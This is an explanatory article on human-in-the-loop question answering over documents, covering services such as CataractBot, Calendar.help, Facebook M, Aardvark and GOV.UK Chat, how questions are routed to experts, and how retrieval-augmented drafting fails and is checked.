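# Human-in-the-loop question answering over documents

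## How people and AI share the work of answering

In human-in-the-loop question answering, an AI component drafts answers from a set of documents, while people check the drafts and answer what the AI cannot. Organisations use it where a wrong answer can do harm and where the people who know the right one have little time. An operator is anyone who checks drafts or answers questions in such a service, and an expert is an operator with specialist knowledge, such as a surgeon. A draft is any answer the AI writes, whether or not a person sees it before the user does.

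In *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, Ho and Jain follow one question through CataractBot, a chatbot for patients of an Indian eye hospital. A patient asks on WhatsApp when it is safe to wash their hair after cataract surgery. Software classifies the question as medical, so it will go to a doctor. Questions about logistics go to a patient coordinator. The AI searches documents that the hospital's doctors curated and drafts a reply that hair washing is safe three days after the operation. The patient sees this draft immediately, with a question mark beside it because no doctor has checked it yet.

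The surgeon who will operate on that patient receives the question and the draft answer, and judges whether the answer is correct and complete. The surgeon can choose yes, choose no, or pass the question to the coordinator. In the demonstration, the surgeon chooses no, and the service notifies the patient that the earlier answer was invalid and a corrected one is coming. The surgeon types shorthand for "two weeks", a language model turns it into a polite full sentence, and the patient receives it with a green tick and a note that the doctor has verified it. The service also stores the correction. When another patient asks about shampoo after surgery, the service immediately sends the verified answer, along with a question about whether it helps.

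The draft was wrong by eleven days. A patient can act on it before the surgeon reviews it, because surgeons review drafts only when they have time. This arrangement gives patients a first reply without a wait, and surgeons don't have to be constantly available.

### What the AI does, and where it stops

The documents used for the hair-washing draft come from the service's knowledge base, the set of approved documents the AI should answer from. Approval matters because a language model is also trained on a great deal of other text, some of it wrong and some true only of other hospitals.

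The older way of using such documents is extractive question answering, in which a model finds the passage that answers a question and copies it out. In *Understanding Questions that Arise When Working with Business Documents*, Jahanbakhsh, Nouri and colleagues (2022) tested a document assistant of this kind inside Microsoft. Copying rules out invented wording, but a model that only copies cannot count things or reconcile two passages, and it can still copy the wrong passage.

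Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a writing step. Software searches the knowledge base for the passages most relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. The model writes new text, so it can combine facts from several documents and fit the reply to how the user asked.

A generative model can write statements that the passages do not support. These are usually called hallucinations, but "unsupported answers" is more exact, because a statement the documents do not back may still be true. A draft can also follow its passage faithfully and still mislead, if the passage is out of date or concerns a different operation. RAG makes unsupported answers rarer but does not rule them out. Ho and Jain report that their system, which ties the model to the knowledge base, did better than a fully generative one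 whose output they could not control.

When the knowledge base has nothing useful, the AI can abstain, or decline to answer. If a patient asks about doing pranayama, a yogic breathing exercise, after surgery, CataractBot replies that it does not know, and the doctor answers instead. Abstaining needlessly takes up an operator's time, but the user gets a guess if the AI answers when it should have abstained.

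A handoff passes a question or conversation from the AI to an operator, and an escalation passes it from one operator to another, usually someone more senior or more available. Calendar.help, a meeting scheduler built at Microsoft (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017), had both. Software tried each small step of a request, such as working out how long the meeting should last. If the result had low confidence, or no automation existed for that step, the step went to a worker who needed no special skill. That worker could press a button labelled "I can't answer", which sent the request to a scheduling expert. In the trials, the same people staffed both levels, working from separate queues. The operator role can also be shared among several people. CataractBot relies on one surgeon, while ASHABot, a related service for Indian community health workers, relies on a pool of supervisors.

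### Four ways to divide the work

Services differ mainly in which draft answers an operator checks and when. To compare the options, suppose users ask 100 questions, the AI would get 10 of them wrong, and an operator who checks a wrong draft notices the error seven times in ten.

Under approval before sending, an operator reads every draft and then sends, edits or replaces it. If ten of 100 drafts are wrong and operators catch seven of them, three wrong answers reach users. Operators must check all 100 drafts, and every user waits for a check, including the 90 whose drafts were already right. The British advice tool Caddy works this way, as did the Microsoft document assistant and, apparently, Facebook M, a concierge that Facebook tested in its Messenger app from 2015. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*, a contractor reviewed each reply that the software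 proposed and either passed it along or, if it didn't make sense, wrote a new one. Either choice also gave the software an example to learn from. The safety of this arrangement depends on how many errors operators catch. If tired operators notice only two of the ten, eight wrong answers go out with a person's approval.

CataractBot sends answers to users before they are checked. Operators still do 100 checks, but they can do them when it suits them, and users don't wait for a first answer. All ten wrong drafts reach users, and seven are later corrected. Whether that is acceptable depends on how soon people act on the answers. A patient who asks about hair washing a week before the operation can safely wait until the next day for the surgeon's reply, but the same delay might seriously harm a patient whose eye hurts tonight.

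Operators' work falls substantially only when they stop seeing some of the drafts. With handoff on failure, the AI answers the questions it can and passes the rest to operators. Suppose it abstains on 20 of the 100 questions, including six of the ten it would have got wrong. Operators now handle only those 20, though they must write a full answer to each instead of checking a draft. The other 80 users get an instant reply, but four of those replies are wrong and nobody is due to review them. Spotting errors is now the software's job instead of the operator's, so the result depends on whether it abstains on the questions it would get wrong. Abstaining on 20 questions at random would catch two of the ten errors on average.

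In live takeover, the AI chats with the user until the user asks for a person or something else triggers the change, and from then on an operator writes the replies. The operator can ask what the user meant, which is hard to do from a queue of drafts. But somebody has to be free at that moment and has to catch up on the conversation while the user waits. Big Medium's *Facebook's Perfect, Impossible Chatbot* quotes the journalist Tom Simonite, who says that when M's algorithms failed, a person took over invisibly and replied as if the software were still in charge. That differs from the account of contractors reviewing every reply, but both could be true, since services often mix arrangements. CataractBot, for example, sends most drafts unchecked but leaves the pranayama question to the doctor.

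### The assistants that came before

Hybrid assistants existed before the language models that now write the drafts, and people did most of the writing in the early ones. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) let Microsoft Word users hire workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to shorten and proofread text. About 30% of such workers' results on open-ended tasks were poor, so Soylent split each job into three stages. Some workers found the passages that needed attention, others rewrote them, and a third group voted out the bad rewrites.

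*Chorus* (Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues, 2013) had crowd workers propose replies and vote on them, while the user appeared to be conversing with a single partner. In tests with 12 users and 100 workers, it answered about 93% of queries appropriately, and tasks took 44.6 seconds on average, compared with 103.4 seconds with one worker. The design relied partly on the assumption that people recognise a correct answer more easily than they produce one. Every service in which operators check drafts relies on the same assumption.

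The team behind Chorus then tried to automate it. Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018), in *Evorus*, added chatbots whose replies competed with the crowd's. They expected the software's mistakes to be tolerable if the crowd chose among the replies. *On Automating Conversations* (Huang, 2019) reports that 12.44% of the replies sent were automatic, and that raters found the conversations about as good as before. Automation saved little labour, since by Huang's averages the crowd sent 1.37 messages for each user message, compared with 1.49 without automation.

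Facebook M brought the idea to consumers, with contractors who booked restaurants and argued with cable companies on users' behalf. They worked around the clock for more than two years, but the full service never got past what CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) calls a small pool of test users. Facebook closed it on 19 January 2018, saying that it had learned a lot about what people wanted from an assistant. The Register, in *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018), attributed the failure to M's reliance on staff whenever it could not understand a question, which left it no way to grow. That is an outsider's reading, but it fits with Facebook's decision to keep "M suggestions", an automatic feature that offered stickers, polls and stock replies.

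Calendar.help lasted longer. Its workers read emails and settled meeting times, and their answers also served as training data for later automation. In the last trial, in 2016, 39% of requests never reached the expert level and took an average of 2.6 minutes of staff time, while the rest took 19.3 minutes. The average across all requests was nearly 13 minutes, whereas one user guessed that handing over a meeting saved three to five minutes.

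The project became a commercial product (Microsoft Research, *Scheduler*) and went on sale in June 2021. According to Valdez's *Scheduler, a new Microsoft 365 service, makes scheduling meetings easier and faster* (2021), the software by then completed most requests alone, and support staff saw a meeting's details only when the software failed and opened a ticket. Microsoft retired the product on 1 September 2023 without giving a reason. *Microsoft to Close Cortana Scheduler Service* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2022) suggests that too few customers may have been willing to pay the extra $10 per user per month.

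### What language models changed

In these assistants, people read vague requests, worked out what users wanted and composed replies, while software could do only parts of that work. Large language models took over much of the composing. *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?* (2023) argued that such models fit easily into Soylent's sequence of finding, fixing and verifying. In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt crowdsourcing pipelines with models in place of workers. The models reproduced some of the workers' abilities, and success depended on the skills each step required and on how well the person setting the task understood the model. Later models write and follow instructions much better.

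Some crowd workers had already begun using language models to do their tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated how many Mechanical Turk workers were doing this, and concluded that machines already produced a large part of the text that requesters thought they were buying from people. Operators in a question-answering service can do the same. An operator who pastes a draft answer into another chatbot and forwards the verdict is a much weaker safeguard than the service's designers assumed.

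*On replacing humans with human simulators in human-in-the-loop systems* (2025) examines whether language models can meet the needs that led designers to involve people. The chapter compares two voice assistants for smart speakers, one running on a language model and the other on human workers. Both had problems with speech recognition errors and conversations that cut off, and each also had difficulties that the other rarely met. Where people were employed to write fluently, a model can now do the job. In the cataract example, the surgeon contributes a single fact, two weeks, and the model writes the sentence around it, which is nearly the reverse of the early Chorus. But Ho and Jain also found that an answer gains a lot of trust when the patient's own doctor has verified it, and better writing from the model does not provide that trust.

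## What people ask, and who is able to answer

A surgeon knows the answer to a question about hair washing after surgery, and a hospital can write it down. Answers to questions that come up in office work are more scattered. They may be in the open document, in its edit history, in another file, or known only to a colleague. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe this range in detail because they collected questions from Microsoft employees working on Word documents.

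### What Microsoft employees asked

Earlier question-answering models learned mostly from questions that crowd workers or web searchers asked about finished, public documents. These people had usually not written the document and often knew little about it. The Microsoft team ran a two-phase study to learn what people ask about business documents they are still writing, reviewing or reading.

During the first phase, 59 employees had a Word add-in installed for a week. Up to six times a day, it prompted them to imagine a skilled assistant inside Word and type whatever they would like to ask it at that moment. It also prompted them to estimate how long they would need to find the answer themselves and to say who might know it. Nobody answered the participants' questions. They submitted 101 during the week and 38 more afterwards, when the team invited extra ones.

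Phase 2 lasted two weeks and did provide answers. Its 41 users sent 130 questions about 61 documents. The researchers acted as operators. They first decided whether they could answer a question, then labelled it by type. For questions about a document's content, an operator pasted the question and the document into a BERT language model that the team had trained for extractive question answering, then sent the passage it found or wrote a reply. For other types, the operator skipped the model and used the file's properties, a web search engine or the company's internal documents.

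Some phase 1 submissions contained several questions, so the two phases together gave 272 items. In 28 of them the participant only said that they had no question, and the team could not classify another four without seeing the document. The remaining 240 fell into these types:

| What the question concerned | Number | Example | What software would need to answer it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information, public | 21 | What "executive bias" means | Web search |
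| Outside information, held in the company | 12 | Where to find a template for a communication plan | Search across company files |
| Outside information, known to the author or collaborators | 22 | The target date for publishing the document | A plan or message that records it |
| Outside information, known to experts | 15 | Which topics a training agenda usually covers | General knowledge, if the topic is a common one |
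| Outside information, other | 2 | Whether a date clashes with the user's calendar | Access to the calendar |
| Help with Word | 61 | How to save a PDF without the comments | Product documentation |
| Content, in a single passage | 19 | How much morale money each person got in June | The document |
| Content, needing reasoning | 25 | How many databases the document mentions | The whole document, sometimes specialist knowledge |
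| Content, overview or summary | 12 | The main points of each section | The whole document |
| Metadata | 32 | When someone last updated the information | File properties and edit history |
| Written style | 10 | Whether any paragraphs are too wordy | The document, and some idea of its readers |
| Visual style | 9 | Why there are odd spaces on the page | The layout as well as the text |

Of the 240 questions, the largest group (72) asked for information from outside the document. Another 61 asked for help with Word, and only 56 were about the document's content. Just 19 (8%) had an answer contained in a single passage, the only kind of answer an extractive model can provide.

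Even that 8% may be too high for ordinary use. One phase 2 participant admitted to testing the system with questions before asking anything useful. The counts also mix questions to a real service with questions to an imaginary one, and they come from a single software company whose staff could discuss a document with its author. The team told participants to ask questions and not to give the assistant editing tasks, so the seven commands among the requests for help with Word are weak evidence of how much people would like to delegate.

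People's questions also depended on their relation to the document. The team classed a file's creator as its author, anyone who had edited or commented on it as a reviewer, and everyone else as a reader. The mix of questions differed significantly between these groups (χ² = 37.78 with 10 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). Authors more often asked for help with Word or for material from elsewhere. They already knew the text, and one participant remarked that Ctrl+F would find most things faster than the assistant. Reviewers asked more about content and recent changes, such as where the last edit was or what they had to do. Readers asked about outside information more often than about content, though the document often prompted the question, as when one reader wanted to know who the competition was.

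Document authors asked 118 of the 240 questions, and sending those questions back to the author is no use. A service can and should work out the user's role from the file's metadata before anyone reads the question.

### What the AI managed in 2022

The AI produced usable answers to three questions, which were 25% of the factual questions in phase 2, 7.3% of the content questions and 2.3% of all questions. Operators sent two of the answers unchanged and added information to the third. In every other attempt, the AI found no answer or returned an irrelevant passage.

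Users waited a median of 17 minutes for a reply and an average of 1.5 hours, because a few replies took much longer, particularly outside working hours. Most of the wait was for an operator to become free, so the AI's answers arrived hardly sooner than the ones people wrote. The 31 users who completed the final survey rated their satisfaction at 3.45 out of 5 on average, and four were dissatisfied. The team found no link between a user's waiting times and satisfaction, though with 31 people only a strong link would have shown up. Opinions on speed varied, with one user calling a couple of hours quick and another complaining about a five-minute delay.

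Users who described unhelpful answers complained most often about questions that required specialist knowledge. The researchers had marked such questions unanswerable and suggested asking the author or a collaborator. The satisfaction score is therefore for a service staffed by diligent generalists, with no experts. The operators worked for the same company as the users, tried to answer outside working hours, and imitated the terse style of software where they could. An outside contractor would probably do worse, and a specialist would do better on the questions that disappointed people most.

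In Phase 1, participants thought they could answer most content questions themselves in under 20 minutes. The questions they expected to take hours, or could not answer at all, concerned outside information and how Word works. Help with those questions would probably save the most time, but an assistant that knows only the open document is best at content questions, which people need less help with.

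### Which questions software can now take over

The low success rate in 2022 came from a model that could only copy passages. No published study has tested current models on the same questions type by type, so the best guide to which types they can answer is what each type requires.

Content questions have changed most. A current model can read a whole document, count the databases in it, list the action items and summarise each section. These tasks account for 37 of the 56 content questions. Some also need professional judgement, for example on a legal clause or a financial forecast, so an expert still needs to check the model's draft, even if it reads well.

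Company-specific material remains harder. *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025) tested six leading models of the time on 14 workplace tasks and found serious gaps wherever the content was company-specific. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, but they can't work out what an internal code name stands for by reasoning alone, so somebody has to supply the document that explains it.

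Many such documents come from searches across company files. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a one-month pilot in which an assistant answered from wikis, policy manuals, help articles and product documentation, with citations. Its 55 users asked about 4,000 questions, roughly 73 each, compared with about three each in two weeks at Microsoft. Instant replies and a wider range of sources probably explain part of the gap, though the companies and tasks also differed. The number of questions doesn't show whether the assistant answered them correctly.

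For help questions, the nearest recent evidence comes from university supercomputing. *Before the Ticket* (2026) compared five systems on 400 past support requests. One used RAG over the official documentation, and another used a model fine-tuned on resolved requests. The fine-tuned model agreed best with what staff had told users, and a system that combined both tools did no better. Staff replies seem to contain practical knowledge that the manuals lack, although the results also varied with the choice of AI judge and the length of the answers. Where staff had resolved a request by doing something for the user, the team rewrote the resolution as instructions the user could follow. They also filtered out replies containing claims that an action had been taken. An assistant trained on the raw replies might tell a user that it had fixed a problem when it had done nothing.

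A document's text rarely records metadata such as who moved the file or when, so a RAG system that searches only text must abstain or guess. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues proposed translating questions about metadata into requests to the software that stores the file. Models that call external tools can now do this if someone has connected them to the edit history.

Across all types, about 200 of the 240 questions look answerable by software with the right access, though its accuracy on them could vary widely. The team assigned the other 37 to authors, collaborators and experts, but current models can now answer some of these too, such as by suggesting topics for a training agenda from general knowledge. A service that permits only approved documents would have to forbid that answer, even if it were sensible, or pass the question to a person.

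The publishing date is harder to find. If a project plan records it, search may find it. If the team agreed on it in a corridor, only someone who was there can answer, and if nobody has decided, the asker needs to reach the person who will. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) offers a partial solution to the problem of unwritten knowledge. Given enough records of experts at work, capable models could put into words what the experts had never written down. The experiment covered only mathematics tutoring, where an expert's skill shows in the conversation itself. The method may recover how an experienced colleague usually handles a problem, but not a date that appears in no record.

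### How a question finds the right person

One phase 2 participant asked, "When is this slated for release?" A service has to take several steps to get that question to someone who can answer it.

The system first classifies the question. CataractBot uses only two types, medical and logistical, but office questions need finer ones, and the wording alone often doesn't settle the type. "What is client sdk?" is a content question if the document defines the term and a request for outside information if the document only mentions it. Vague questions cause more trouble. In *Clarifications and Question Specificity in Synchronous Social Q&A*, Kato, White and colleagues (2013) analysed conversations in a workplace service and found that openings such as "I need help with mail access" led to requests for clarification, long exchanges and poor answers. Software can ask for the missing detail before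 it interrupts anyone.

The service next checks that the link to the document works and who has permission to open it. It can search for a release date only after these checks, and a failed search shows that the answer is elsewhere. In phase 2, a missing or broken link was enough to make a content question unanswerable.

The service then looks for someone who can answer. For the release date, the edit history already lists the author and collaborators, so the service doesn't need an elaborate model of expertise. This case is also more common, with 22 questions for authors and collaborators and 15 for experts. When the author is asking, or the question goes beyond the document, the service has to search more widely. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest using people's job roles, how close they are to the asker in the organisation, and their work on similar documents.

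Every request interrupts someone who has other work. White, Richardson and Liu studied how quickly a service should contact further candidates (*Effects of Community Size and Contact Rate in Synchronous Social Q&A*, 2011). Contacting them faster shortens the wait but interrupts more people. Richardson and White used data from a service with more than 2,000 users to predict whether a question would get an answer, how many people would receive it and whether the asker would be satisfied (*Supporting Synchronous Social Q&A Throughout the Question Lifecycle*, 2011). Warning the asker that a question is likely to fail gives them a chance to rephrase or withdraw it. Even the right person may not reply. Wang, Hou and colleagues note that research had concentrated on choosing the respondent and paid little attention to motivating them, and they ran a workplace experiment on how to present the request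 (*Answerer Engagement In An Enterprise Social Question & Answering System*).

If the service chose the wrong person, that person passes the question on, preferably to a named colleague, and the service records the refusal so that it chooses better next time. Learned deferral automates part of this process by having software learn from past results which of several experts to send a question to. Operators of the Microsoft prototype could tell users to ask the author but could not forward the question, so users had to find the right person themselves.

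### Aardvark and IM an Expert

Two older services did nothing but match questions with people. Horowitz and Kamvar (2010), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Social Search Engine*, describe Aardvark, which sent questions by chat, email or text message to people in the asker's extended social network. It gave each candidate a score:

score = p(person | asker) × Σ [ p(person | topic) × p(topic | question) ]

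The sum runs over all topics and estimates how well a person's knowledge fits the question. The factor in front measures how well that person and the asker fit each other, based on mutual friends, shared workplaces and similar habits of conversation. Suppose a question is 70% about contracts and 30% about cloud services. Asha scores 0.10 on contracts and 0.02 on cloud services, so her knowledge score is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.076. Ben scores 0.02 and 0.20, so his is 0.074. If Asha's connection to the asker is 0.01 and Ben's is 0.03, Ben's final score is about three times hers, despite his slightly lower knowledge score.

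Aardvark took each person's topics from those they listed, those their friends trusted them on, and their profiles and status updates. It lowered a topic's weight if the person declined questions about it or received bad feedback. It favoured people who were online and had not recently received a request, and excluded anyone whose settings ruled out contact at that hour. It then asked candidates, one or a few at a time, whether they would take a question. They could accept, refer it to a friend or pass. Passing caused no embarrassment because the asker never learned whom Aardvark had approached.

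In the month to 20 October 2009, 87.7% of questions on Aardvark received at least one answer, with a median answer time of 6 minutes and 37 seconds. Askers who gave feedback rated 70.4% of answers good and 15.5% bad. About a fifth of all users had written 85% of the answers, and 38% of the people Aardvark had contacted had answered at least one question.

These results came mostly from requests for opinions and recommendations, which someone similar to the asker can often answer better. Askers rated 76% of answers from within their network good, compared with 68% of those from outside it. When the question is about a contract, the answerer's closeness to the asker makes a reply more welcome but no more accurate, so a workplace service that used this formula would need to give much less weight to the connection between them.

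IM an Expert, built at Microsoft, applied the idea inside organisations. According to Microsoft's *Lync IM an Expert* (2012), employees described their expertise in keywords, repeating a word to signal greater proficiency, and the software also indexed web pages listed in their profiles. When someone asked a question, it opened a chat between them and an available expert. If nobody was free, it saved the question on a website where others could answer it later or forward it to a colleague. Employees chose how often the service could contact them, and a leaderboard rewarded those who answered often and well.

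*Balanced routing of questions to experts* (Richardson, White and Brill, 2014), a patent by some of the same researchers, describes a system for enforcing reciprocity. It counts each participant's questions and answers, and blocks new questions from anyone whose two counts are out of balance. This protects experts from heavy users, but it would also block new employees, who have many questions and few answers to give, unless they earn credit in other ways the patent allows, such as recommending an expert.

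### Finding experts from their work records

Self-described keywords go out of date and depend on people bothering to enter them. Newer systems infer expertise from everyday work. *Announcing People Skills general availability and new Skills agent* (Mighell, 2025) presents Microsoft's People Skills, which builds profiles from documents, emails, chats and meetings and matches them to a list of more than 16,000 skills. Employees can correct their profiles, hide them or opt out. Mighell calls the profiles accurate but gives no error rate.

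*LLM-Powered Knowledge Graphs for Enterprise Intelligence and Analytics* (Kumar, Ishan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links people, projects and topics in a graph. A user can upload a whole discussion thread, and the system extracts the skills it involves, follows the links to people who have worked with them, and has a language model rank the candidates. This suits document questions because the document can serve as the query. The company that built the system also evaluated it.

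*Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) tested how well seven language models from 2024 and 2025 could estimate people's knowledge from 27,188 messages in an organisation's Slack, a workplace chat service. The study compared the models' estimates with the ratings that 27 of those people gave themselves. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best model was off by 21 points on average and the worst by 33. Errors that large mean software can build a shortlist but cannot reliably choose between two competent colleagues. Estimates were worse when message histories were very short, but beyond that more messages did not help much, perhaps because so much workplace chat is greetings and scheduling. The self-ratings are also an imperfect measure, because people misjudge their own skill.

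A list of skills also misses much of what matters in document questions, because someone may know cloud contracts well but know nothing about the deal in the file. A service could first ask the people who worked on the document, and use inferred skills to find someone else only if those people can't help.

### Who may read the document

Passing a question to a person often means showing that person the document. In phase 2, users chose whether to attach a link that gave the operators access to the whole text. Most did, since the operators were Microsoft employees and the links required company credentials. But two survey respondents raised privacy concerns, and one wanted to search a document's properties without giving full access. Users would probably be more reluctant if the operators came from outside the company or the files were more sensitive.

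A non-disclosure agreement is the simplest safeguard. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that Calendar.help had its workers sign one. The operator still sees everything, so answer quality doesn't suffer, but the agreement can only discourage leaks, not prevent them. Calendar.help also cut its tasks down to the details needed for scheduling. That is easy for a meeting, where a line or two of an email may be enough, but harder for a question about a report, because nobody knows in advance which pages matter.

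Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose that future research try splitting the document among several workers, none of whom would see all of it. This could work for the 19 questions that a single passage answers, though every worker would have to check a segment and most would find nothing. It fails for questions that need an overview, and it makes reasoning unreliable. Workers who each count the databases in their own segment will count some twice, because the same database may appear under different names on different pages. The team suggests that some workers could summarise their segments for others, so that nobody needs to know the whole document in detail, but then the person who writes the final answer can't notice what a summary has left out.

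Restricted access can take several forms:

- Showing an operator only the file's properties is enough for most of the 32 metadata questions and for almost nothing else.
- Showing only the passages that the AI retrieved lets an operator check whether the draft matches them. The operator can't see that the search missed a relevant paragraph, or that a later section reverses an earlier one, so this restriction hides some of the errors that checking is meant to catch.
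- Sending questions only to people who can already open the document discloses nothing new and gives them the full text. It often shuts out the specialist from another department, and the few people left may be busy.

A service can also send the specialist a general version of the question with the confidential details removed, but an answer that is correct in general may be wrong for the case in the document.

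If software answers the question, nothing has to be disclosed to a colleague, but the document may still leave the company. Watanabe and Ishimaru sent Slack messages to outside AI providers with the participants' consent. They warn that many organisations could not accept this, and suggest running models on the organisation's own servers. The models an organisation can run itself are often weaker than the best commercial ones, so the answers may be worse.

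IM an Expert kept past questions and answers searchable, which spares experts from repeating themselves, and let users decide whether to save their transcripts. A stored answer drawn from a restricted document can reveal what the document says, so a service should show it only to people allowed to open the document.

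## How the AI drafts an answer, and the signs that it has failed

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) drafts an answer in several steps. Each step can fail in its own way, and some failures produce signs that a service can detect and use to decide when to send the question to a person.

GOV.UK Chat, a current public service, works this way. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it to answer questions using the guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's website. GDS released it quietly in the GOV.UK app in March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). No operator checks an answer before the user reads it.

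In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, tried the assistant on common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that an imagined user with a pension of £33,000 asked whether to give back a "heating payment", meaning the winter fuel payment, and the assistant answered no. The government can recover this payment from people whose total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so the answer is right only if the user has no more than £2,000 of other taxable income.

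### Splitting, searching and reranking

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into chunks, which are passages short enough to search and compare individually. GOV.UK Chat cuts pages at their headings and stores each chunk with the headings above it (GDS, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). GDS's *DSIT*, an official transparency record, reported roughly 700,000 chunks from about 100,000 pages in October 2025.

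Splitting a document into chunks can separate a rule from its conditions. Suppose one section of the guidance gives the £35,000 limit and the next explains which income counts. If the search returns only the chunk with the limit, the model's input shows a pension below the limit but doesn't mention other income.

Some answers are not in the knowledge base. GDS filters out most of GOV.UK's 700,000 or more pages, mainly to remove personal data. The assistant also lacks the detailed manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). If an answer exists only in those manuals, the assistant should abstain and preferably say why. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a component that tells the user whether the knowledge base lacks the whole topic or only the needed fact. If nobody has written the answer down, software can also ask a person. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens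 and colleagues, 2025) treats human experts as another source that the search step can consult.

To search by meaning, an embedding model turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question. Software then usually measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

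Here q is the question's list and c is the chunk's. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. This is how "heating payment" can match a page about the winter fuel payment. Searching by meaning works less well for exact names and codes, so many systems also search by keyword. GDS has experimented with this combination, known as hybrid search.

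A typical pipeline finds 200 candidate chunks and passes five to the model, according to *Covering the Unseen* (2026), so the right one can easily be left out. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 700 answerable questions from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. Hybrid search ranked the passage behind the question in the top five in 91% of cases, and the model didn't receive it in the other 9%. GOV.UK Chat searches about sixty times as many chunks, so more passages compete for each place.

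Earlier messages can also cause search errors, because the assistant uses them to interpret each new question. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) advises users to clear the chat before changing topic because this makes answers more accurate. Otherwise, someone who asks about a parent's pension and then changes topic might get an answer that is still about the parent.

Reranking improves the order of the candidates before the final cut. GOV.UK Chat combines similarity with weights for document type to rank current and authoritative guidance higher. Similarity alone can't screen out outdated pages, because last year's rule and this year's may differ by a single number. Broome (2026), in *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, quotes officials who found a Google AI summary giving the cost of setting up a charity as £40 by post or £13 online. The officials gave the current fees, for incorporating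 a company, as £124 and £100. They don't trace the error, but an old page could easily cause one like it.

If two contradictory passages both survive reranking, the model has to detect the conflict. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tested this and found that Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and abstained, whereas many other models relied on one passage and ignored the other. But Claude Sonnet 4 also abstained wrongly at an average rate of 26%, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GOV.UK Chat was running on Claude Sonnet 4 in October 2025.

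### Writing the answer and checking its citations

A language model first classifies the user's message by type. GOV.UK Chat handles greetings, requests for advice and factual questions differently, and it can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. For the pension question, the best response would have been to ask about the user's other income or make the answer conditional on it.

The answer to that question depends on the user's total income, which only the user or the tax authority knows. GOV.UK contains the rule, but the assistant has no access to tax records. Some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their details, and GDS says it is working on a handoff to departments' support staff. General chatbots fail in the same way. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, found that the model Qwen3-32B had given a small charity the standard Self Assessment deadline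 without asking for its legal form, which determines what return it must file and when.

The model then receives the chosen chunks, with their headings and page descriptions, and an instruction to answer using only GOV.UK guidance. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the model gives a partial answer. When *LIT-RAGBench* supplied passages with pieces missing, most models declined to answer, but models often supplied the missing information themselves when the question was ambiguous and general knowledge suggested an answer.

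Checking a citation involves two tests. The first is whether the model received the cited passage, which ordinary code can check. The second is whether the passage supports the statement. Evaluators often break an answer into single facts and test each one, as *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) does when it compares chatbots' answers with GOV.UK. The winter fuel answer could pass both tests, since £33,000 is below the limit. But it omits a condition, and checking each statement in the answer will not reveal the omission.

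GOV.UK Chat runs a second check on each answer. It sends the text to a language model again with a numbered list of rules, and the model returns the numbers of any rules the answer breaks. The examples in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* cover personal data, advice on illegal activity and political rhetoric, and GDS also mentions tone and quality. None of these rules requires the passages to support every statement. Users therefore have to do much of the fact-checking themselves, using links under each answer to the pages the assistant drew on (GDS's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024)).

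### How GOV.UK Chat went from 76% to 90%

GDS tested the assistant in two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

Subject experts and automated tools evaluated the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every requirement for published GOV.UK content. The automated tools used a language model to measure how many of an answer's facts were right, how many of the necessary facts the answer included, whether it addressed the question, and whether it kept to the retrieved guidance.

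GDS credits the improvement to its own data scientists and to better models. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in late 2024 (GDS's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024)) and had moved to Anthropic's Claude by the second pilot. Search, instructions and models all changed in the same period, so it's impossible to tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

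Many of the remaining errors were answers that covered only part of the question. GDS doesn't report what share were incomplete or how many were plainly false. The missing part may be trivial, or it may be the condition that decides whether someone owes money.

The assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, about 79 of every 100 such questions get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one and 12 get none. Accuracy may be lower on individual topics. LITRG found this for tax, though it tested far fewer questions and published no percentage. In one reply, the assistant wrongly told a user that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. Tax was among the topics people asked about most after the March release.

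### Signals that a draft may be wrong

Nothing in the text of the nine inaccurate answers shows that they are wrong. A service therefore needs a score that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so it can send answers that score below a threshold to an operator.

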